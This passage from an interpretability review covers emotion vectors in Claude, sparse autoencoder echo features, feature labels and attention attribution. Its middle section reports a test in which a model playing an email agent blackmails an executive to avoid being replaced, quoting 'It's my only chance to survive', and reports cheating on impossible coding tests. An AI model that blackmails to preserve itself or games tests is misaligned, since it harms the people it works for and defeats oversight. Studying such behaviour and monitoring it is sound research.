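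The two groups of directions had different effects when used for steering. The researchers gave the model a neutral greeting, "Hi, Claude.", and added one direction while it replied. With the present-speaker direction for "afraid", the reply included "I don't know what to do. I don't know who to tell." With the other-speaker direction, it included "You're safe." The other-speaker direction for "angry" produced an apology. Not every reply was this clear, and the one for "calm" was disconnected chatter about friends.

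The other-speaker directions seem to include something of how the present speaker would react. The present-speaker emotions closest to the other speaker's "angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of about 0.33 to 0.36. Those closest to the other speaker's "afraid" included "valiant" and "vigilant", which suggest protection, but also "afraid" itself. An interpreter could correctly label a direction "the other speaker is angry" and still miss the part that concerns the present speaker's apologetic reaction.

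Some of this overlap could come from the dialogues. The researchers assigned emotions at random, but the model that generated the dialogues may have been better at writing an angry person with an apologetic AI than with a jubilant one. The averages would then include part of the expected reaction.

### A search for emotions that persist

The emotion vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant at the moment. But a person who has received terrible news usually stays sad while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that represents a speaker's emotion at every position, whether or not the speaker expresses it.

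They generated dialogues and stories in which an opening passage described a speaker's emotion, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict it from activations during that speaker's turns. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on held-out examples was well above that:

| How the speaker's words relate to the emotion | Accuracy |
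|---|---|
| The speaker expresses it naturally | 71.3% |
| The speaker hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| The speaker talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The speaker tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| The speaker discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

These figures alone do not show that the search succeeded. When the researchers ran the probe over a large set of natural documents, as they had with the story vectors, its values were very low overall, and the passages where it was most active had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated texts instead of a general representation of emotion.

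The way they made the texts gives another reason for doubt. For the neutral topics, they used existing dialogues and generated only the opening passage, so the speaker's words could contain no hint of the emotion. Accuracy was lowest there. In the other conditions, the model was told the emotion before it wrote the speaker's words, and may have left traces of it in the wording. Even so, the 38.6 per cent accuracy on neutral topics is far above chance, which suggests that attention carried some information from the opening passage into the conversation. The emotion would then be available at those positions, but that would not show that the model keeps it active in ordinary text.

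Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if the model represents a character's lasting emotion, it probably does so nonlinearly or stores it in the keys and values at earlier positions, where attention can retrieve it when needed. So when the Assistant seems concerned throughout a conversation, the model may be retrieving the same emotion repeatedly rather than keeping one signal active.

A related experiment shows that a label can misdescribe a direction even when it specifies the speaker. The researchers averaged activations from dialogues in which one speaker had a reason to feel one emotion but displayed another. In other documents, the average for secretly angry speakers was most active where people said things like "I am not angry", although the researchers had expected that it might represent concealed anger. When they steered with the corresponding direction for fear, a character whose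 life was in danger replied "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

They called these directions *emotion deflection* vectors, because they seem to represent an emotion that the context implies but the speaker does not express. The anger version was active in the Assistant's calm replies to insults, while the ordinary "angry" vector was not. An interpreter who kept the original label would have concluded that the Assistant was secretly angry. Steering with the deflection vectors had little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail in the test described below, which is further evidence that they do not represent suppressed anger.

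### Emotion vectors that change the Assistant's behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues' central claim is that the ordinary emotion vectors affect what the Assistant does. They first tested this by having the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, such as helping with creative writing or defrauding elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which rate each activity by how it fares in these pairings. Steering with "blissful" at the words describing an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated more positively with preference without steering also tended to raise scores more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

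In a harder test, the model played Alex, an AI with access to a company's email. Alex learns that it is about to be replaced, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of trials without steering. (The final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful.) Steering changed the rate greatly, at a strength equal to 5 per cent of the typical size of the residual stream:

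- Towards "desperate": 72 per cent
- Away from "calm": 66 per cent
- Towards "calm" or away from "desperate": 0 per cent

Steering towards the "desperate" vector had a similar effect on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of attempts when steered away from "desperate" and in about 70 per cent when steered towards it. On one task, steering towards it made cheating more likely without any visible emotion in the model's reasoning. This is good evidence that the vectors influence behaviour and are not just a record of emotional words.

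The blackmail rates alone would not show whose desperation had increased, because the researchers steered throughout the scenario, including both Kyle's emails and Alex's reasoning. The model's text gives a better indication. In one steered transcript, Alex decided to threaten Kyle because "It's my only chance to survive," so the added desperation had become Alex's, at least in that case.

A simpler experiment shows how the surrounding text determines whom an added emotion applies to. The researchers asked "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was, and started the reply with "He feels". Steering with any of 12 emotion vectors made the matching emotion word, such as "sad", "proud" or "afraid", more likely. When they instead asked "How do you feel?" and started the reply with "I feel", the same vectors again made the matching words more likely, but the words now described the Assistant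 and the continuations were more hesitant.

### When "afraid" is active during the Assistant's turn

An active "afraid" vector therefore does not show who is afraid, even when the Assistant is speaking. When a user asked whether it was safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the vector was active in the Assistant's reply at phrases such as "risk of sudden death", which described a danger to the user. When another user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, the "guilty" vector was active throughout the monologue. An interpreter who took every emotion in the Assistant's turn as the Assistant's own would mistake the character's guilt for the Assistant's.

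The referent can also change within a single transcript. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first rose sharply at an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair private. It rose again when Alex considered its options and decided to threaten him. A monitor that reported only the vector's activity would give the same alarm for Kyle's panic and for Alex's. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors to trigger extra scrutiny of a model's outputs. An alarm about the wrong person might be tolerable for that purpose, but not if the vector is used as evidence about the model's own state.

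The same caution applies to the effects of training. When the models were asked how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering them, the "brooding" vector was much more active at the colon in the trained model than in the base model, and the trained model's reply was gloomier. The researchers take such changes to mean that training makes the model represent the Assistant as more inclined to low-key, negative responses. This interpretation describes the character and what it is about to say, and leaves open whether anything persists after the reply.

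Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on emotional humans and driven by these representations. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they acknowledge that they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, disputes even the functional claim. Emotions in biological systems reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and Goldenberg argues that Claude's representations change its output without doing this. *Functional Emotion Without Character* accepts the evidence for emotion concepts but not for complete artificial emotions. The steering results are compatible with both criticisms, since a representation can make blackmail more likely without being a full emotional state or belonging permanently to one character.

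### Replication in a base model

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction with newly generated stories and Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant. The overall arrangement of the emotions was similar. The main axis separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings at 0.72, against 0.81 in the original study. The axis from low to high intensity correlated with them at 0.67, against 0.66, but appeared clearly only in later layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The replication did not include the steering experiments or the tests with the dosage, the party, negation and two people.

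Much of the arrangement was already present in Gemma's token embeddings. These come before any attention, so they can't represent whose emotion a text describes. The replication therefore supports the existence of emotion directions but adds no evidence on how models associate them with particular people.

Hollowell also checked which token each vector was most active on in 47,274 natural documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. In the 148 highest-ranking documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 9 times. The passages around the peaks usually suited the emotion, so the vectors were more reliable for locating emotional passages than for locating the relevant word.

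For 36 emotions, activity peaked on the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name to protect their privacy. The bound reading, in which the emotion belongs to the person named there, is especially likely to mislead here. In Hollowell's example, "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the causal mask prevents "overjoyed" from affecting the vector at the name. The activity must come from earlier text, the model's prediction of what follows, or the placeholder's odd format.

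## Whether a sparse dictionary and its labels record whom a feature is about

Bogdan and Lindsey's probes could distinguish "the current character is tall" from "the previous character is tall", but they relied on labels that an SAE does not get in training. No published experiment appears to have checked whether an SAE for a real language model learns a separate feature for each. The relevant evidence consists of a theoretical prediction, some toy models, and studies of what SAE features and their labels tend to capture.

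### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas predict two features per concept, provided the model adds the previous entity's content $y$ to the current entity's content $x$ by way of a matrix $A$, as in the earlier example. Suppose there are $m$ concepts, each with its own direction $v_i$. Each has a 1-in-$m$ chance of being present in $x$ and, independently, the same chance of being present in $y$. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 where concept $i$ is present and 0 elsewhere, then

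$$z = x + Ay = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,(A v_i)$$

The vector $z$ is therefore a sparse sum of $2m$ directions. If $A$ is random, the directions $Av_i$ are almost perpendicular to the original ones. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. An SAE that could recover the $m$ directions from examples of $x$ should then recover all $2m$ from examples of $z$. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates *echo features*.

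In the four coordinates of that example, "tall" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "cool" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and their echoes are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The training data would contain vectors such as these:

- a tall person after a cool one: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- a cool person after a tall one: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- a tall person after a tall one: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- a cool person after a cool one: (0, 1, 0, 1)

An SAE could also learn one feature for each of these four combinations. This would take four features, the same number as the separate directions, and only one would be active at a time. But with 100 traits, there are 200 separate directions and 10,000 combinations. Each direction is present at one position in 100, while each combination is present at only one in 10,000. The prediction therefore depends on there being many concepts that combine freely.

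In a real model, a single attention head passes on only part of a vector, so some concepts may have no echo. Several heads with different matrices could also give one concept several echoes. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features in a dictionary. Bogdan and Lindsey's results make a pure rotation unlikely, but a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others might still pair them.

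A model could also record order without using separate directions. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes a small attention-only transformer that has to copy two tokens in order and encodes the order in their relative weights within a sum. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) applies SAEs to this model. The strength of one feature had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, and rescaling that feature swapped 49.8 per cent of all outputs. The evidence so far comes from one toy task, but if a language model treated people this way, "cool" at 2.0 and "tall" at 1.0 might mean that the cool person came last, and an interpreter who noted only which features were active would miss this.

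### A direction that predicts but steers poorly

Echo features could also mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If the direction for toxic content was $v_{\text{tox}}$ before this layer, there are now two such directions, $v_{\text{tox}}$ for the current word and $Av_{\text{tox}}$ for the previous word. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, and that token is a harmless function word such as "the". The only information about toxicity at that token concerns the previous word, so the probe learns $Av_{\text{tox}}$ and may predict toxic text well.

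To make the text less toxic, the researcher subtracts $Av_{\text{tox}}$ at every position. Suppose, with invented weights, that the model's tendency to write a toxic next word is 0.9 times the current word's toxicity plus 0.1 times the previous word's, and that both words have toxicity 1. Subtracting $Av_{\text{tox}}$ reduces the tendency from 1.0 to 0.9, whereas subtracting $v_{\text{tox}}$ would reduce it to 0.1. Wattenberg and Viégas expect the best intervention to subtract both directions in unequal amounts.

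They call this a predict/control discrepancy and cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. Echo features are one possible cause, but a probe can also pick up on correlations that the model does not use. Still, if steering with a "toxic" feature has little effect, the feature may nonetheless record toxicity in an earlier word.

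### Separate features, shared labels or a merged feature

If a model does keep the two kinds of tallness apart, what an interpreter finds at the last full stop depends on the dictionary and its labels.

| Dictionary | "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." | "Bob is tall and cool." |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features, different labels | "current entity is cool", "previous entity is tall" | "current entity is cool", "current entity is tall" |
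| Separate features, same label | "cool" (no. 12), "tall" (no. 907) | "cool" (no. 12), "tall" (no. 35) |
| One merged feature | "cool" (no. 12), "tall" (no. 35) | "cool" (no. 12), "tall" (no. 35) |

If a dictionary has separate "tall" features for the current and previous entities, and their labels distinguish them, the interpreter still has to look up who the previous entity was. If the two features share a label, their index numbers still differ, but an interpreter who noticed both would probably dismiss one as a duplicate. If the dictionary merges them into one feature, the list of active features doesn't show which entity it describes. The difference between the texts might survive in the reconstruction error, but interpreters rarely read it.

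The training loss suggests which outcome to expect. Suppose the two tallness directions have length 1 and cosine $c$, and occur equally often. If a dictionary has only one feature for both, its best direction lies halfway between them, and each occurrence leaves a squared error of $(1-c)/2$ (ignoring the sparsity penalty). At $c$ = 0.9 the error is only 0.05, so merging them loses little. At $c$ = 0.11, the correlation between Bogdan and Lindsey's slot weights, it would be about 0.45, and a second feature would be worth having if the dictionary has room for it.

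But sparsity can favour merging features even when their directions are perpendicular. In a text about a basketball team, a tall person often follows another tall person. Using a separate feature of strength 1 for each person's tallness incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, whereas one feature pointing along their sum incurs only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this incentive to form composite features from factors that often occur together, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports the effect in models with two hidden dimensions. An interpreter might label such a feature "tall people" without realising that it requires two of them.

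The SAE may also leave out the previous entity's trait altogether. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences about a giver and a recipient, like those in *From Correlation to Cause*, and compared SAEs with a dictionary they built from labels for the recipient, the giver and which name came first. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model's answer than the labelled dictionary did.

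When the same activations contained two relevant attributes, the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on these sentences tended to learn only the stronger one, even if it was only slightly stronger. They call this *feature occlusion* and reproduced it in toy models. They also found that properties with only two values could split into many features with no clear meaning. Their study concerned names and roles, not traits, but it is among the closest tests on a real model. If Alice's tallness is weaker than Bob's coolness in Bob's sentence, occlusion could remove it from the list. The bound reading would then be right about Bob only because the SAE had missed Alice's tallness.

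### A toy model whose bindings researchers had located

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares an SAE's features with a binding mechanism that the researchers had worked out by other means. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks to look up facts. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a team member's account of what appears to be the same experiment, gives the details.

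Each prompt listed between five and eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value, with a comma at the end. A question followed. In ordinary words, the model might receive "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London," and then "lives-in Alice ?", and had to answer "Paris". The question reversed the order of entity and relation so that the model could not simply continue a repeated sequence. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly. It did so in two stages:

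1. In the first layer, one head brings the entity and the relation together at the comma after each fact. The researchers call this combination the *address*. The other head copies the value to the same comma. At the question mark, the first layer also gathers the entity and relation from the question.
2. In the second layer, each head compares the question's address with the address at every comma, attends to the match and retrieves the value stored there.

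Linear probes on the address head's output recovered the entity–relation pair with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then averaged the output for each of the 1,000 pairs and fitted a sum of separate parts to the averages:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every pair, $u_e$ depends only on the entity and $v_r$ only on the relation. These three terms explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. To test whether the model uses the address, the researchers took the address that matched the question, copied it to the wrong comma and corrupted the original. The model's preference for the right answer had been 24.5 on its scoring scale. After the change, the model preferred the value at the wrong comma just as strongly.

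The SAEs had 1,024 features and reconstructed the activations well enough that the model still answered every question correctly. To see whether individual features matched the variables in the circuit, the researchers picked the feature that best identified each value of a variable and calculated its F1 score. The score is 1 if the feature is active in all the right cases and no others.

| Variable | Activations | Mean best F1 |
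|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Value | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.958 |
| Entity–relation pair | Residual stream after the first layer | 0.195 |

The lowest score overstates the dictionary's failure, because with 1,000 pairs and 1,024 features, the dictionary barely had room for a feature per pair. The address is also a sum, so a good dictionary would have separate features for entities and relations, and an interpreter who found "Alice" and "lives-in" at the same comma could combine them. The entity score of 0.585 is harder to excuse, because a probe recovered every entity from the same activations. In the residual stream, an interpreter would usually find a clear feature for "Paris" but might find no clear indication of who lives there.

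The experiment shows that a near-perfect reconstruction can support every answer the model gives even when the individual features don't identify whom a fact is about. Each comma stored only one fact, so the experiment doesn't show how an SAE would represent two people's traits at one position.

### The pull towards the current token

A previous entity's trait also competes with the current token for the dictionary's features. Including a feature of strength $s$ that is present at a fraction $p$ of positions reduces the average squared error by roughly $ps^2$. Suppose a common word appears at one position in 1,000 with strength 2, and "the previous entity is tall" appears at one in 10,000 with strength 1.1. Including a feature for the word then reduces the error by about 33 times as much as including one for the trait.

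In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied this imbalance mainly in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. Some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one. The most recent tokens also account for much of a vector. When they gave the model only the last three tokens, its activations were generally close to those from the full text.

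Their remedy is a table with one learned vector $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, which they add to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The table accounts for what the token alone predicts, so the features can represent the rest. Fewer than 5 per cent of features in the resulting SAEs responded strongly to any single token. The average blind rating of 20 features from each SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one common design. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion about quality.

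A feature for the word "Bob" that is active at "Bob" is harmless because it is about that word. But a list full of such features can make the bound reading seem more reliable than it is, because so many entries obviously match the token. With a lookup table, the list consists largely of what the context has added. At "Bob" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", that would include Alice's tallness if the SAE represents it at all. Removing token features therefore makes the list more informative, but readers must work out whom a larger share of the remaining features is about.

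A feature can also respond to particular words while seeming to represent something more general. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested SAE features that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on other text, and found none that passed all their tests. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without any reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became active, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote unrelated texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

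Ma and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which reasoning text always contains one cue, such as "wait", with strength $a$ along its own direction. The other features of reasoning have total strength $b$, spread across many other directions in a way that varies from text to text. A sparse code with penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, while the other coefficients are typically around 0.1, so most of them become zero. Their theorem implies that the code retains, on average, at most about 5 per cent of the varied part's squared strength.

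Character traits may have the same problem. A text can suggest that a character is calm in countless ways, whereas the word "calm" is a single stable cue. A feature labelled "calm person" might activate on the word no matter whom it describes, and fail to activate for a calm character whom the text never calls calm. This extends Ma and colleagues' argument to a case they did not study. They present the theorem as motivation for their tests, not as a model of how SAEs train in practice.

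### Why labels lose the referent

A labeller may well call a feature for "the previous entity is tall" simply "tall people", because every top passage mentions somebody tall. Scoring the label may not expose the mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, have a language model judge each description against four passages of 128 tokens in which the feature is active and four in which it is inactive. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that match the description and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones that do not, the score is

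$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

All four active passages would mention a tall person, so $r^+$ = 1. Four inactive passages from a large collection would probably mention none, so $r^-$ = 1 as well. The label "tall people" would then get a perfect score even though it omits what distinguishes the feature from an ordinary "tall" feature. If the four inactive passages had each described one tall person and nobody else, $r^-$ and the score would both have been 0. Random selection will seldom supply such passages, so the same label could score perfectly for both features of an echo pair.

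Two labels for the same feature can also differ without either recording whom the feature is about. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, displays two labels for a feature from GPT-2 Small, each written by a different language model from lists of tokens and activation strengths. One label describes comparisons or connections between elements or entities, and the other ties the comparisons to the concept of "relation". Neither specifies which entities the feature concerns, or whether they are the ones named where it is active. A description based on the model's weights would avoid the bias of top passages, but it would only list tokens that the feature responds to or predicts, such as "tall", without showing who is tall.

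### SAEs that use more than one position

A standard SAE's training loss is a sum with one term per position, so shuffling the positions would not change it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the features at different positions are statistically independent. If $f_t$ is the set of feature strengths at position $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty, the assumed probability of all the features in a text is, in simplified form, a product of separate terms:

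$$P(f_1, \ldots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}$$

Real activations are far from independent. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the vectors at the preceding 500 positions explained up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current vector. Vectors later in a text also seemed to represent more concepts, whereas a standard SAE assumes that the number stays about the same. Nothing in the SAE's training links the "tall" feature in Alice's sentence to a "tall" feature in Bob's, although both record the same fact about Alice.

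Several newer designs relax the assumption, but none appears to have been tested on whether its features distinguish one person's trait from another's. Lubana and colleagues tested theirs on boundaries between events and on sentences that are easy to misparse at first. Luo and colleagues measured reconstruction, how well features predict a text's current subject, and how well they help detect malicious instructions in long documents. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on document retrieval, classification, steering and detecting backtracking in reasoning. How the designs work still gives some idea of what they would do with Alice and Bob.

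Lubana and colleagues' *Temporal SAE* divides each vector into a part that it can predict from earlier positions, using attention, and a part that is new. This separates old information from new, which is different from separating information about the previous entity from information about the current one. At the end of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", Alice's tallness would probably fall into the predictable part and Bob's coolness into the new one. But in "Alice is tall. She is kind.", Alice's tallness would also be predictable, even though she is still the current entity.

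A feature for "the current entity is tall" should switch off abruptly when the text moves from Alice to Bob. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier design with almost the same name, uses training that discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. That training is better suited to a feature for "somebody here is tall".

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE gives each feature $j$ a running state $h_j$, which mixes its past activity with its new activation $a_j$:

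$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is a learned rate of persistence, not the sparsity weight. If a "tall" feature has $\lambda_j$ = 0.8 and is active only at the word "tall", with strength 1, its state is 0.2 there and still about 0.07 at the end of Bob's sentence, five tokens later. Each feature carries forward only its own activity, along its own direction, so the state can't change "the current entity is tall" into "the previous entity is tall" when the text changes subject. The SAE could still learn a separate feature for the previous entity, but only as a standard SAE would.

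Wang and colleagues average the activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 34.8 per cent of the features in one version of their SAE represented high-level concepts, compared with 17.2 per cent for a standard SAE. That version also detected backtracking in 66 per cent of cases after the researchers removed cue words, while the token-level SAEs detected it in less than 5 per cent. Averaging therefore seems to reduce the dependence on particular words that Ma and colleagues found.

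The average still mixes people's traits. In the four coordinates from before, the last full stop has the vector (0, 2.1, 1.1, 0). If the first full stop, where Alice is the current entity, has the vector (1.1, 0, 0, 0), the average of the two is (0.55, 1.05, 0.55, 0). Even a dictionary with separate, correctly labelled features would list "the current entity is tall" alongside "the current entity is cool" for this average, as though one person were both.

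## Tracing a feature's content to its source positions

Even if neither the dictionary nor the label records whom a "tall" feature at the end of Bob's sentence is about, an interpreter can try to trace where its content came from. Only attention moves content between positions, so it should be possible to follow tallness back to the sentence about Alice. Simply looking up which earlier position a head attended to most is an unreliable way to do this.

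### Attention weight and copied content

A position's contribution depends on its attention weight and on what the OV circuit copies from it. A head can give a position a large weight and copy almost nothing. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, combine both factors in a *head loading*. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

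$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the two halves of the head's OV circuit. The term in brackets measures how strongly the head maps the source direction onto the target direction.

Suppose a "tall" feature is active with strength 1 at the last full stop of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", and a start-of-text marker comes before "Alice". One head attends to three positions.

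| Source position | Feature there | Attention | $a_s$ | Bracketed term | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | "start of text" | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| " tall" | "tall" | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| " cool" | "cool" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

Although the marker receives 70 per cent of the attention, it contributes the least to what the head adds. The word " tall" receives 20 per cent of the attention and contributes 91 per cent of what the head adds.

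Real attention heads behave similarly. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, studied GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". They put a start marker before each prompt. At three heads that copy the correct name, the content from that name's position had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the head's output, compared with 0.08 for the content from the marker.

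This affected their attributions, which assign credit to tokens and model components, not to SAE features. When the method used attention weights for every step back except the first, the correct name ranked first in 64 per cent of prompts. Excluding the marker raised this to 99 per cent, so the marker had ranked first in many of the other prompts. When the method instead weighted positions by their contribution to the head's output, the correct name ranked first in 97 per cent of prompts, even with the marker included.

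### Source positions for attention features

Attribution by source position is simplest for an SAE trained on the output of attention. Once the attention weights are known, that output is a sum over source positions, and so is the activation of each feature before the ReLU. For an SAE on the output of a single head, feature $k$ at position $i$ has the value

$$b_k + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V)\cdot w_k$$

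where $W_V$ forms the content that the head copies from each position, and $a_{ij}$ is again an attention weight. Each term in the sum is the share that position $j$ contributes. Kissane and colleagues, whose "say 'board'" feature came from an SAE of this general kind, call the shares *direct feature attribution*.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained such SAEs on every head in GPT-2 Small. One feature in the first layer was active at "then" in sentences like "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then". It was active there because, in the weights, features for "then" direct attention to features for "If", and the "If" features promote this output feature. An interpreter who examined only "then" would miss the feature's dependence on "If".

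The same calculation might attribute a "tall" feature at the end of Bob's sentence to the word " tall". But if the trait reached Bob's sentence by way of the first full stop, the largest share could go to that full stop. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues therefore made the method recursive:

1. Find the source position that contributes most to an attention feature.
2. Divide the residual stream at that position into SAE features, and find those that matter most.
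3. Trace each of them to features in the outputs of earlier attention layers, then repeat from there.

They tried this on "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where a feature promoting words like "he" and "his" was active at the end. The first step led back to " is". One feature there, active on words that follow names, drew partly on an earlier attention feature for the word after "Dave". Information about Dave had therefore passed through " is", and an interpreter who stopped after one step would have mistaken " is" for the source.

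The trace also had large gaps. At " is", the SAE's reconstruction error contributed more than any single feature. Most of the feature that led back to Dave came from an MLP block, which the method could not trace through.

### Edges that cross positions

An *attribution graph* extends this approach to a whole prompt. Its nodes are active features, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs from transcoder features, and Lindsey and colleagues did the same to trace the planned rhyme back to the line break. A transcoder reads and writes at a single position, so every edge between two positions runs through attention.

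These graphs hold the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt, which makes the contributions additive. Each edge sums over every head, and every chain of heads, that could have carried the content. An edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" therefore shows that content moved between the two positions, but not which heads moved it or why they attended there.

Separating the chains quickly becomes impractical. In a model with 12 heads per layer, content can pass through any head or stay where it is, so there are 13 options at each layer. Over ten layers this makes 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion, before counting the choice of intermediate positions.

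Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to keep the number manageable:

- A *multi-token transcoder* replaces the attention layer with features that each move between positions through a learned mixture of the model's heads.
- SAEs on the output of every attention layer can supply extra nodes between the transcoder features.
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer make it possible to connect only features in adjacent layers.

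They chose the last option because, with the other two, reconstruction errors built up across layers until they dominated the attributions. Each edge now spans a single layer and has one part that runs through attention, one through the MLP block, and one that the residual stream carries forward. The attention part divides into head loadings, one per head. A chain of heads appears as several consecutive edges, with features at each position where the content stopped.

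With this design, contributions through an MLP block are no longer linear, so Kamath and colleagues estimate them from gradients, and these estimates may be valid only for the prompt at hand. Head loadings use the direction that the target feature writes rather than the encoder vector that determines when it is active. The loadings are useful for comparing sources and heads, but they do not add up to the target's activation.

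### Why a head attends to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph had a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to this prediction, meaning the model produced the name because it attended to its earlier occurrence. The edge identifies the source token but doesn't explain how the model chose it over all the others, which is the hard part of the task.

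*QK attribution* explains the choice by dividing an attention score into pairs of features. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the vectors at the attending position $i$ and the attended position $j$. Substituting both reconstructions into the score, and leaving out the constant scaling, gives

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{k,l} f_k(x_i)\, f_l(x_j)\; d_k W_{QK}\, d_l^{\top} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

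Each term in the sum pairs a feature on the *query side*, where attention comes from, with one on the *key side*, where it goes. An interpreter can rank the pairs by the size of their terms. QK attribution covers the features active on a particular prompt, whereas Liu and Deng's projections use the same weights but no text.

Kamath and colleagues used it to reconstruct how the model finds the name, with SAE features throughout. The mechanism has two stages.

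At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to the previous token, "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads turn an "Aunt" feature into a "the last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally", which marks it as an aunt's name.

At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally" and turn the "Sally" features there into "say Sally" features. Two kinds of match raise the attention score, one that would favour any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles.

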